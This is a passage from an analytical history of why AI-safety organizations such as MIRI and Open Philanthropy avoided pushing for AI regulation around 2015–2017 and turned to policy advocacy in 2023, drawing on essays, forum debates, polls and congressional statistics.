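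People who explain the turn of 2023 by timelines may mean that long timelines had made policy work seem useless, or that short timelines are enough to make it seem worthwhile. Someone can accept one claim and reject the other. For example, long timelines may have put people off policy work in 2015–2017 even if shorter timelines alone would not have been enough to draw them into it.

There is some evidence that long timelines made policy work seem useless, at least where it meant immediate rules. Bostrom and Walsh both cited how far off the danger was. But long or uncertain timelines did not rule out policy work. Karnofsky wanted to fund policy analysis, his organization later paid for CSET, and Hibbard called for strict rules. Long timelines seem to have had the weaker effect of making organizations prefer preparation to campaigning.

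We can learn much less from this period about whether short timelines are enough. Hardly anyone in the safety organizations publicly expected AGI within ten years, so there was no group with short timelines to observe. There is still a general reason to doubt that they are enough. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two people who accept the same forecast can make different decisions because their goals, options, constraints and attitudes to risk differ. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and RAND had language models write most of the report's first draft, but MIRI's choices illustrate the point. MIRI went to the laboratories, where it had good contacts, when its forecast was somewhat shorter.

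An organization that expected AGI by 2025 would also have needed a policy to propose in 2017. It would have had to believe the government could carry out that policy without driving research abroad or turning AI researchers against the subject of safety.

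## Fear of premature regulation and the lack of proposals

Karnofsky warned in 2016, when he made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, that safety organizations could do harm just by drawing attention to the subject. He thought publicity might lead to regulation, and that regulating the AI of that time would probably backfire. This reason for staying out of politics is distinct from the expectation that AGI was far away, though the two overlap.

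### How publicity could do harm

Karnofsky feared a chain of events:

1. Someone tries to raise the profile of AI risk, and the media exaggerate it or get it wrong. He believed this had already happened to some degree.
2. The coverage makes premature or badly designed regulation more likely.
3. AI researchers who oppose such regulation become hostile to any discussion of AI risk.

The last step could happen without any new law. Researchers would only have to believe that safety organizations were making one more likely.

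Karnofsky thought early rules might slow down AI systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. Losing the goodwill of leading AI researchers would also be harmful, because he wanted them to lead much of the safety work. He trusted them to judge which technical problems were worth studying, and Open Philanthropy would not have joined FLI's grant program in 2015 if its own nontechnical staff had chosen the winners.

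Karnofsky was wary of funding policy work for the same reason. People employed to think and talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. But he still saw a reason for Open Philanthropy to fund such work, partly to hold governments back. AI risk had by then received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that he considered premature regulation "already a live risk." He therefore wanted institutions that would publicly analyze whether and when governments should intervene, even if they argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

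Other organizations were cautious too. In the article that AI Impacts reprinted, Farquhar wrote that all of them were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issue badly, and suggested that someone might fill the resulting gap in outreach within a year or two. MIRI had shown similar caution the previous summer, when it advised the White House against broad regulation.

Events only partly confirmed the fear. To find critics, Karnofsky's team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not know well. They spoke with 25 and met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been skeptical declined to talk. But the team was describing a careful plan for research, so Musk's 2017 call for a regulator was a better test. Several leading researchers ridiculed it. Even so, LeCun and Etzioni continued to support safety research, and Congress did not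 pass even the mild AI bill that followed. The worst outcomes in Karnofsky's chain did not occur, though a joint campaign by the safety organizations might have provoked more hostility than one businessman's speech did.

### Did the fear depend on long timelines?

The case for waiting to regulate depended partly on how soon dangerous AI was expected. Karnofsky's claim that existing systems posed few risks is a good reason to wait only if there will be time to act later. Someone who expected dangerous AI in three years could agree with him about the systems of 2016 and still want legislators to start immediately.

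The risk of driving research abroad has little to do with timelines. It might even worry people more when AGI seems close, because they would have less time to persuade the countries that gained researchers to adopt their own rules.

Wanting to keep researchers' goodwill doesn't require long timelines either. Karnofsky would have needed their help whether AGI was ten years away or fifty. Shorter timelines could even make their goodwill more valuable, as MIRI concluded in 2017 about the leading laboratories. But someone who expects AGI very soon may decide to risk that goodwill, because there will be no later chance to use it.

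Long timelines were probably not the main cause of the fear, because the same arguments were still common in 2022, after people had come to expect AGI sooner.

### The 2022 debate on slowing AI

That year the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, compared AI safety to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community." His readers' most common question about AI safety was why the movement did not oppose AI companies or demand regulation. Even clumsy rules might work, since European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

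Alexander gave several reasons for the movement's restraint. One was that its members had founded, led or funded the most advanced companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007, and former OpenAI safety researchers had started Anthropic. Another was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that cared about safety, and so help their competitors. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

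Alexander also worried that turning against the companies could damage goodwill toward AI safety. The companies paid for safety teams and let them use the newest models. Students and academics were neutral or friendly toward safety work, but a fight with the companies might lead them to see its supporters as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for starting one "pretty slim."

He later objected when people cited him as an opponent of slowing AI. In notes on his essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he explained that he had meant to survey opinions, and in March 2023 he wrote that he did not oppose slowing AI. The essay is therefore better evidence of what people around him believed in 2022 than of his own position.

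Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, challenged these beliefs in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She wrote that people in her part of the field had spent a decade and a half on an enormously ambitious technical problem, yet dismissed persuading others to hold back as hopeless. She tentatively favored trying to slow AI, but she mainly asked people to think about it before rejecting it. She also pointed out that societies often restrain valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and human genetic engineering, out of concern for safety or ethics.

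One common objection was that regulators did not understand advanced AI and would make the wrong rules. Grace replied that slowing a broad field takes little understanding, and that badly informed rules do it all the time, usually by accident. Karnofsky had counted slower progress among the harms of bad regulation, but Grace saw it as the goal, so they could have agreed on what a clumsy law would do and still disagreed about whether to support it. The timing of a delay also matters, because in 2016 it would have held back mostly harmless systems, whereas the most advanced models were much more capable when Grace was writing.

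Grace also quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought a campaign for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as their enemies. The last step in Karnofsky's chain, six years earlier, was similar. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either. The median researcher in surveys seemed to put the chance that AI would do so at 5% to 10%. She accepted that companies might punish their critics but objected to treating a request for caution as a betrayal. People outside the safety organizations could also make the request, and they had no special relationship with the companies to lose.

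### Is it always better to race?

Grace used a simple game to respond to the worry that a less careful competitor would win. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice in an ordinary arms race like this one.

Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe and nobody wins anything. These are the average results for the first player:

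| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the other player does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, building is always better, and above 90%, holding back is always better.

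Grace stressed that her numbers were invented and that extinction would be far worse, relative to the cost of building AI, than in her example. If each player lost 100 units in the catastrophe instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, within the range the median researcher seemed to believe. The game shows that having competitors is not enough to make slowing down foolish. It does not prove that AI companies or countries would cooperate, and players who disagree about the danger might still race.

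### Barnett's five-year condition

Four days after Grace's essay, Matthew Barnett agreed with many of her arguments but defended caution about rules in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). Digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images, and some wanted to hire a lobbyist to push for stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought people worried about extinction should join the artists to slow AI.

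Barnett feared that badly chosen rules would be hard to replace and might make AI more dangerous. For example, if copyright law allowed companies to train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, safety researchers might be unable to get the data they needed. He preferred to wait for rules designed to prevent extinction.

He made an exception for very short timelines. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he wrote, helping friendly groups pass poorly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible." With more time, better opportunities would probably come. This exception links the fear of premature regulation directly to timelines. By the same reasoning, a person can expect AGI fairly soon, perhaps in eight or ten years, and still oppose acting on the first opportunity.

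A commenter, scasper, replied that almost any rule that makes risky AI harder or less profitable to develop will slow it down. Scasper thought the important question was whether the rule would hinder safety research more than it hindered dangerous research, and Barnett had not shown that it would. A better forecast of AGI would not have settled their disagreement, which was about the effects of particular rules.

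The field also remained cautious about regulation after it turned to policy. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their ability to act. They believe some policies can reduce risk without much effect on innovation. Karnofsky might well have accepted that advice in 2016, but he would have needed to know which policies could do this.

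### Muehlhauser's search for goals

Farquhar noticed the shortage of ideas in 2017. He thought non-technical work had received less of the field's new money because it was less clear how to train people for it. He suggested creating a master's or doctoral program. Luke Muehlhauser, who had reviewed the evidence on timelines for Karnofsky and later led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, faced the same problem for years.

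Muehlhauser began his account of those grants for Open Philanthropy with a success from another field. When the Soviet Union started to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and terrorists or hostile states might have obtained some of them. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a group of experts to study the danger. The physicist Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

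Later that year, the senators introduced a bill that Carter helped draft. The resulting program spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states secure or destroy their weapons, and by 2013 it had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. In Kingdon's terms, Carter's group had a solution ready while officials were paying attention, and the senators acted as policy entrepreneurs.

Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, not to claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons. Carter's group could work quickly because fewer unguarded warheads were obviously better than more. With AI, however, Muehlhauser often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would make the world safer or more dangerous.

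Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent accidents or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less hostile by making everyone richer, or might leave too little time to prepare. Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" because it is unclear whether the effect is positive or negative.

A risk of doing harm can ruin the case for a grant. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If instead the chance of benefit is 25% and there is a 15% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each, even though the grant is just as likely to have some effect. A funder comparing the grant with other uses of the money might reasonably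 reject it.

*A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) is addressed to people who, like Muehlhauser, give great weight to humanity's long-term future. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing policy goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement on which ones would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. He thought agreement might have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

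The lack of agreement limited spending. Since about 2015, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance to spend money as quickly as it wanted. A bigger budget would not have helped, because few people both shared its concerns and had the right skills, and it was hard to design useful research projects for people who did not share those concerns.

Muehlhauser advised people to gain experience and credibility for a future "AI crunch time," when the most important decisions might be made. If this period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Although 2025 was only four years away, he still had no list of policies to campaign for, so long timelines cannot fully explain the lack of proposals. They may explain part of it, because someone who was sure that the crunch would begin in 2025, rather than possibly as late as 2060,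 might have settled for a less certain policy.

Alexander noticed the same lack of proposals in 2022. When he asked people who worked on AI policy what the plan was, they said somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret.

### What governments could regulate by 2023

By April 2023 Muehlhauser had a list. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, wrote that much had changed in the previous two years. He still thought the United States generally regulated too much, but he supported ambitious rules for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. His ideas fall into four groups:

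| What the policy affects | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Require security features on advanced chips; track the chips and license large clusters of them; create ways to shut clusters down quickly |
| The most capable models | License their development; control their export; require strong information security; require safety tests, some by independent auditors |
| The conduct of AI companies | Require reports of certain incidents; clarify liability for harm; let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law |
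| Government research funds | Pay for particular kinds of safety research; pay for research on defending computer systems |

Most of these ideas depend on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers train the most capable models by running huge numbers of advanced chips together, so a government can look for the chips without judging how intelligent a program is. Muehlhauser suggested, for example, that export controls could cover models trained with at least as much compute as $1 billion could buy at the time. For chips, officials could reuse the performance threshold from the US export controls of October 2022.

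The ideas also support one another. A government that tracks advanced chips can find out who is assembling enough of them to train a leading model. It can then require one license for the cluster and another for the model, with security measures and safety tests as conditions of the second. Without tracking, a company could avoid the other rules by using undeclared chips.

In 2016 Manuel Beltran and Bill Hibbard proposed licenses and a search for hidden systems, but neither said how large a system had to be before the rules applied. Many people in the field had also grown up with the idea that a brilliant programmer might build AGI alone in a basement. If that were possible, licensing large data centers would be useless.

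Research after 2015 gave the field better reasons to focus on chips. The work Muehlhauser had found most informative included research on the semiconductor supply chain by CSET, the think tank Open Philanthropy had funded, and OpenAI's studies of how AI performance depends on compute. This supports Karnofsky's view that preparation would be worthwhile, since a 2019 grant to study policy had helped identify something to regulate by 2023.

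Large language models convinced many people that AGI was closer. They also showed that leading developers needed enormous numbers of chips, which could make AI easier to regulate. An organization that began supporting licenses for large training runs in 2023 may have been reacting to either change, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

Muehlhauser wrote that, to his knowledge, none of the ideas on his list was detailed enough for a government to implement immediately, though experts had begun drafting details for most of them. He left out new international institutions because he had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He published his opinions partly because many people had been asking for such ideas after the recent advances in AI. Political interest thus helped make the proposals public, and the shortage of public proposals in 2016 may partly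 reflect how few people were asking for them.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon brought the list to a wider audience by republishing it in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). *AI policy ideas*, a reading list for people concerned about existential risk, begins with collections of proposals from 2020, 2021 and 2023. Reading lists tend to include recent work, so this is weak evidence that nothing useful existed earlier, but it fits Muehlhauser's account.

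### The dispute over unpreparedness

In mid-2023, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, asked why the community had not been ready for the sudden public interest, and received dozens of replies (*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, 2023). The user did not think technical researchers should have abandoned their work, but argued that in 20 years the field could have trained spokespeople, written material for the public, and placed people in government who were ready to act. In the user's example, MIRI could have founded a Washington think tank that by 2023 would have been pushing for rules on training runs and chip production.

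Some commenters rejected the premise. They pointed out that extinction risk had become a respectable subject, that newspapers were covering it sympathetically, and that the British government was spending millions on safety. They credited the field's earlier work with making this possible. One thought the field had failed only by the standard of people who believed that only strict international treaties would be enough.

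Another commenter had worked in Washington for about a year and a half, knew 10 to 20 people working on AI policy there, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government. Few of them spent time on LessWrong, so they were hard to notice from there. This account fits the growth of governance work described above and weakens the claim that nobody had prepared.

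Other replies defended the field by describing how small it had been. A former FHI researcher recalled that around 2019 people there expected hostility between researchers worried about existing harms from AI and those worried about extinction. They had practical ideas for reducing it, such as helping people from each side attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time. The researcher wrote that dozens of subjects at FHI each deserved a whole organization but received about a fifth of one junior person's time.

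The excuse is plausible for FHI but weaker for the field as a whole. Open Philanthropy had money it could not find good ways to spend, so a lack of funds does not explain why nobody created those organizations, though a lack of suitable people might. The field's leaders had influenced which people it attracted, and several commenters remembered active resistance to persuading the public. According to one, people around MIRI and LessWrong feared that a mass movement would damage the quality of discussion.

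A few commenters thought the problem was timing. One thought the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had surprised most people, who were then distracted by the Covid-19 pandemic. Another had started writing a book for the general public in 2022 and wished they had started earlier. Others emphasized that nobody had a good plan to communicate, and that acting without one could make things worse. They cited OpenAI, which had ended up speeding up AI development.

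All of these explanations come from people recalling their own or their friends' decisions, so they are better evidence of which reasons people found convincing in 2023 than of which ones guided them in 2016. The user who asked the question admitted that the answer seemed obvious only in hindsight. Still, the charge is fair in one respect, since Muehlhauser's own description of his list shows that the field did not have detailed laws ready when politicians began to listen.

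A safety researcher at one of the AI companies gave a different reason for the lack of proposals. The researcher had expected AI risk to become a mainstream concern eventually, but thought the field's requests would grow bolder gradually as more people were convinced. Instead, opinion changed within months, and the researcher wished others had prepared some "huge asks" in advance. The mistake was about how quickly politics would change, so someone with a perfect forecast of AGI could also have made it.

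## What was different in 2023

Opinion about AI risk changed within months in 2023, but Congress had been paying more attention to AI since 2017. Measuring both periods the same way helps show which kinds of attention were new. Following only the organizations that existed in both periods shows how they responded, separate from the effect of new groups joining the field.

### The two openings in numbers

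Most of the figures below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*, published annually by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2022 edition has the earliest counts for Congress, and the 2023 and 2024 editions continue them. The count of organizations lobbying on AI comes from OpenSecrets, a watchdog that tracks money in politics, as reported in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The polls are by Monmouth University (2023), which in January 2023 repeated questions it had first asked in April 2015.

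| Measure | 2015–2017 | In between | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and reports in Congress that mention AI | 17 in 2015–2016; 149 in 2017–2018 | 506 in 2019–2020 | No comparable figure |
| Mentions of AI in congressional proceedings | Few before 2016 | About 80 a year in 2016–2021; 138 in 2022 | 240 |
| Federal AI bills introduced | 1 in 2015 | 134 in 2021; 88 in 2022 | 181 |
| Federal AI bills passed | 1 in 2016–2017 | 3 in 2021; 9 in 2022 | 1 |
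| Federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | 16 in 2022 | 25 |
| Organizations lobbying on AI | No comparable figure | Fewer than 160 in 2022 | 460 |
| Adults who had heard "a lot" about recent AI developments | 12% | Not asked | 35% |
| Adults worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% | Not asked | 55% |

Congress talked about AI far more in 2023 than in the earlier period, and its members introduced far more AI bills, but it passed only one, the same number as in 2016–2017. Stanford HAI reports a total of 13 AI laws for 2016–2021, including three in each year from 2018 to 2021, which leaves one for 2016–2017.

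The count of proceedings is a rough measure. In an earlier version, AI Index (2021) counted each event, such as a speech or the reading of a bill, as one mention, no matter how often the speaker used the phrase. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) is the source of the remark about the years before 2016.

Stanford HAI thought the number of AI bills doubled between 2022 and 2023 probably because of public awareness of systems such as ChatGPT. Part of the increase may be due to timing, because each Congress begins in an odd-numbered year and members tend to introduce many of their bills early. Between 2021 and 2023, the first years of two successive Congresses, the number rose by only 35%.

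Congress's interest in AI had grown faster in earlier years. The number of congressional bills and reports mentioning AI rose almost ninefold between 2015–2016 and 2017–2018, then more than tripled in the next two years. Safety organizations did not respond with a wave of demands, so lawmakers' general interest in AI was evidently not enough to produce one.

None of the counts separates concern about catastrophe from interest in AI as a tool or an industry. One 2023 bill would have trained federal managers to use AI, and another would have helped the Defense Department buy AI for cybersecurity. Others were closer to the concerns of safety organizations. A Senate bill would have had health officials assess whether AI could help someone develop biological weapons. The National AI Commission Act would have created a commission to design a comprehensive regulatory framework, whereas the committee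 proposed in the 2017 FUTURE of AI Act would only have given advice.

Lobbying is the largest gap in the data. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that the number of AI lobbyists rose 120% between 2022 and 2023 after four years at similar levels, but its data start in 2019. Lobbying was probably no heavier in 2016 than in 2019–2022, but this is a guess.

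Most of the new lobbying came from industry rather than safety organizations. According to ABC News, industry lobbyists spent their time explaining AI to lawmakers and their staff, and people on both sides thought this had helped to hold off regulation. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that the 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2025 were all corporations or trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had told the White House in 2016 that existing laws were enough, had the most, at 91. OpenSecrets counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024 (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025). Companies seem to have believed that Congress might act.

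### Was there public demand in 2015?

In April 2015, three months after the Puerto Rico letter, 44% of Americans told Monmouth's pollsters they were very or somewhat worried about AI threatening humanity's existence. The worry was not limited to elites. But 30% of respondents had never heard of artificial intelligence, and 35% had heard nothing about recent developments. The pollsters had to define AI before asking about it. Many people were probably giving a first reaction to an unfamiliar idea, and few would have written to a senator about it.

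In Monmouth University's announcement of the 2015 results, a computer scientist at the university reassured worried readers by pointing to the "huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence.

By January 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI had nearly tripled, and 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT, which was then two months old. The share worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence had risen by 11 points, more than sampling error would likely produce. The share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%.

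Most of Americans' other opinions about AI had hardly changed. In 2015, 42% thought it would do more harm than good, compared with 41% in 2023. In both years, nearly three-quarters expected it to hurt jobs and the economy. By 2023, Americans had heard much more about AI and worried more about extinction, but they were no more pessimistic about AI overall.

More news about AI does not obviously explain the extra worry, because people who had heard a lot about it were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. The safety organizations' public campaigns cannot explain it either, because the poll came before the pause letter and the extinction statement.

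Monmouth University also found in 2023 that 55% of respondents supported, and 41% opposed, a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Musk had asked the governors for something similar in 2017. The 2015 poll did not include this question, so it is impossible to say whether support had grown.

Adults under 35 were more likely than older adults to support the agency (76% against just under half), but less likely than people aged 55 and older to worry about humanity's survival (46% against 61%). Many voters who wanted regulation must have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs, cheating at school or false news.

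Polls with different wording gave different results in 2023. YouGov found that 46% of more than 20,000 adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by Business Insider, saw AI as a threat to humanity. The first result would suggest a rise of two points from Monmouth's 2015 figure and the second a rise of 17, so only the repeated question is a good guide to the change.

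In 2015–2017, interest in AI risk came mostly from elites. There was some public unease but little public demand for action, so a politician in 2016 had little to gain from a bill about AGI. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* recalled that ordinary people had cared far more about the economy and health care for 15 years, with no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did after ChatGPT.

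### From ChatGPT to the UK summit

The order of events helps show whether safety organizations were responding to new AI systems, to the public or to officials.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22 | FLI publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| March 29 | *TIME* publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt |
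| May 16 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| May 30 | The heads of leading AI companies sign a statement on extinction |
| July 21 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| October 30 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 1 | The UK opens its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| December | Senators hold a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" |

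FLI and Yudkowsky made their demands before the hearing and before every government action in the table, so they cannot have been responding to those events, though they may have noticed that the public had become interested. In 2016, by contrast, the White House asked for advice first, and MIRI and FHI responded by recommending against broad regulation.

The safety organizations also helped create the political opening of 2023. According to Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team, Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In Kingdon's terms, the advocates were policy entrepreneurs who widened the policy window, so officials' interest was partly a result of the turn to policy and possibly also a cause of it.

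Company leaders had also changed their public position. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings irresponsible. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Two weeks later, he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, comparable to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement.

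Like the Asilomar principles, the extinction statement did not call for a particular law, so it doesn't count as a public demand in the sense used here. But it mentioned extinction, which the Puerto Rico letter did not.

Governments responded mainly with promises, orders and new institutions. The seven companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly using outside testers, and to share information about risks. The executive order told the government's standards agency to write guidelines for safe AI. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain announced an institute to test advanced systems. Stanford HAI counted 405 mentions of AI in the British parliament's proceedings that year, up from 146 in 2022 and the most of any of the 80 countries it studied.

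In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, policy researcher Leicht (2024) thought this policy window had been too small for what safety organizations tried to do with it. The fight over SB 1047, a safety bill that California's governor vetoed, had left behind a well-organized opposition. The executive order was in danger after the 2024 election, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Leicht considered the new testing institutes the main success because they built expertise and provoked much less resistance than laws did.

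Leicht's diagnosis is similar to Karnofsky's 2016 warning. Rules for AI that doesn't exist yet impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later, if at all. Advocates also have to describe vivid dangers to win support for such rules, and officials may stop listening if those dangers don't appear soon. Leicht thought it might have been better to wait until the risks were more tangible.

Leicht made an exception for people who believed that 2023 was their only chance, and thought they should if anything have pushed harder. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has more reason than someone who expects it in 40 to believe that a policy window is their only chance, because fewer windows are likely to open before AGI arrives.

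### Hendrycks expected a surge of interest

In the LessWrong discussion, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, recalled concluding in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that a "huge flood of interest" in AI was coming. He did much less technical work that year and spent the time on outreach and on introductory documents for experts and the public.

Hendrycks gave two reasons. He had long thought that Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine once language models did well enough on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects that he had helped create, and he expected models to reach that level in 2023. He had also been to a rich person's party where many well-connected guests were becoming anxious about AI.

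This prediction was partly about AI progress, but it concerned a much nearer event than AGI. A model can threaten Google's business and attract enormous attention long before it can do everything a person can, so Hendrycks could have turned to outreach without shortening his AGI timeline. The guests at the party were an example of elite attention, and he took their interest as a sign that wider interest would follow.

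He also timed publication to attract attention. He finished one paper months before GPT-4's release and held it back until then. He thought another had appeared about a year too early.

Hendrycks wrote this account in mid-2023, after his prediction had come true, and people tend to remember their successful forecasts better than their failed ones. Even so, his change of work in 2022 is hard to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT or to officials. But he was one person at a new organization, and the older organizations are a better test of whether the same people behaved differently in the two periods.

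### MIRI's change of strategy

The people who led MIRI in 2016 still led it in 2023. Nate Soares, who had signed its advice against broad regulation, was chief executive until 2023, when he became president and Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, replaced him. Yudkowsky was still MIRI's best-known researcher. New members therefore cannot explain why MIRI turned to policy.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update describes several years of failure before the turn. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research program MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed" and that the institute was regrouping. It spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing down why it was so pessimistic. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim." MIRI thought smarter-than-human AI was probably coming soon and almost nobody was working on the hardest parts of making it safe.

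By 2022, MIRI had short timelines and little hope for its own research, but it still had not made policy a priority. Until shortly before the update, it had considered a technical solution more likely than an international agreement, despite the lack of progress, because an agreement seemed so difficult. This is strong evidence that short timelines alone were not enough to make MIRI turn to policy.

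It changed its mind, according to the update, because it had lost further hope in technical solutions and its attempts to communicate had met with "moderate success". These reasons and the impressive new models have different implications for the rival explanations.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 persuaded some MIRI staff that world-destroying AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. This is only modest evidence that timelines drove the turn, because MIRI's timelines were already short. In its fall 2023 staff poll, the median forecast for AGI was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, because one person answered 52.

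A median of nine years means AGI around 2032. If MIRI's median in 2017 was around 2035, the expected date moved only about three years earlier, but the expected wait fell from 18 years to nine, mainly because six years had passed. If the 2017 median was later, the forecast changed more. Either way, AGI can come to seem more urgent to an organization partly because time has passed.

MIRI had less hope for research than in 2016, when it had recommended technical work as the best way to learn what needed doing. This weakened one of the main reasons for staying out of politics. Shorter timelines were part of the change, since research is less likely to succeed in nine years than in 40, but MIRI also thought the problem was harder than it had hoped. An organization with the same timelines and a promising research program might have carried on with the research. In the comments on the update, one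 defender of the new strategy admitted that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

Yudkowsky's February interview on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast, and his *TIME* article both got a better reception than MIRI had expected. The extinction statement and the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, seemed especially important to MIRI. These are reasons to think the elite attention of 2015–2017 had been too shallow. They also weaken the old fear that talking about extinction would turn AI researchers against the subject, because some of the most prominent researchers were now talking about it themselves.

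MIRI had much better access to the Senate in 2023 than in 2016. It had no witness at the Senate's 2016 hearing on AI, but Bourgon was one of 16 people whom senators invited to their December 2023 forum on risk and "doomsday scenarios." Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began by asking each of them for their "p(doom)," the probability that AI would lead to catastrophe. MIRI wrote that at the start of the year it would not have predicted this much interest.

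In MIRI's case, the better reception most clearly separates 2023 from 2021–2022. Its effect is hard to isolate, because the new models appeared at about the same time and MIRI's hope for research kept falling. The update was also written after the decision it explains, and an organization may prefer to describe its change of course as a response to good news. But MIRI had recorded the failure of its research program in 2020, so that part of the account doesn't depend on hindsight.

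Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, drew a different conclusion. She supported a short-term push for regulation but thought that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from new rules in the next one to three years. She faced the same political climate as her colleagues but still preferred an approach close to MIRI's in 2017.

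### What MIRI asked for

By 2023 MIRI also had a policy to propose. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement. If governments weren't willing to go that far, MIRI wanted them to build the laws and technical means (an "off switch") to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to.

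MIRI's worries about legislation had nearly reversed since 2016, when it feared broad intervention in a technology that could save lives. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it feared that politicians would bargain strong laws down into "ineffective compromises" (MIRI 2024). It wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. People had advised its staff to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, but MIRI decided to speak bluntly because many other groups were already taking the cautious approach.

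MIRI sought a worldwide shutdown even though few politicians in 2024 would have supported one. It thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but pursued them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less promising. Although greater receptiveness made policy look possible, MIRI decided how much to ask for based on its estimate of the danger rather than on public opinion.

The change also showed in MIRI's staffing. It hired people for media work and started a technical AI governance team, which it planned to expand from two people to between five and eight by the end of 2024. According to Stewart, the team would advise policymakers and answer requests for comments from bodies such as the US standards agency, the European Union and the United Nations, work that MIRI's chief executive had done in 2016. As a charity, MIRI could still do only limited lobbying, so it worked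 with groups that were freer to lobby.

### FLI and the pause letter

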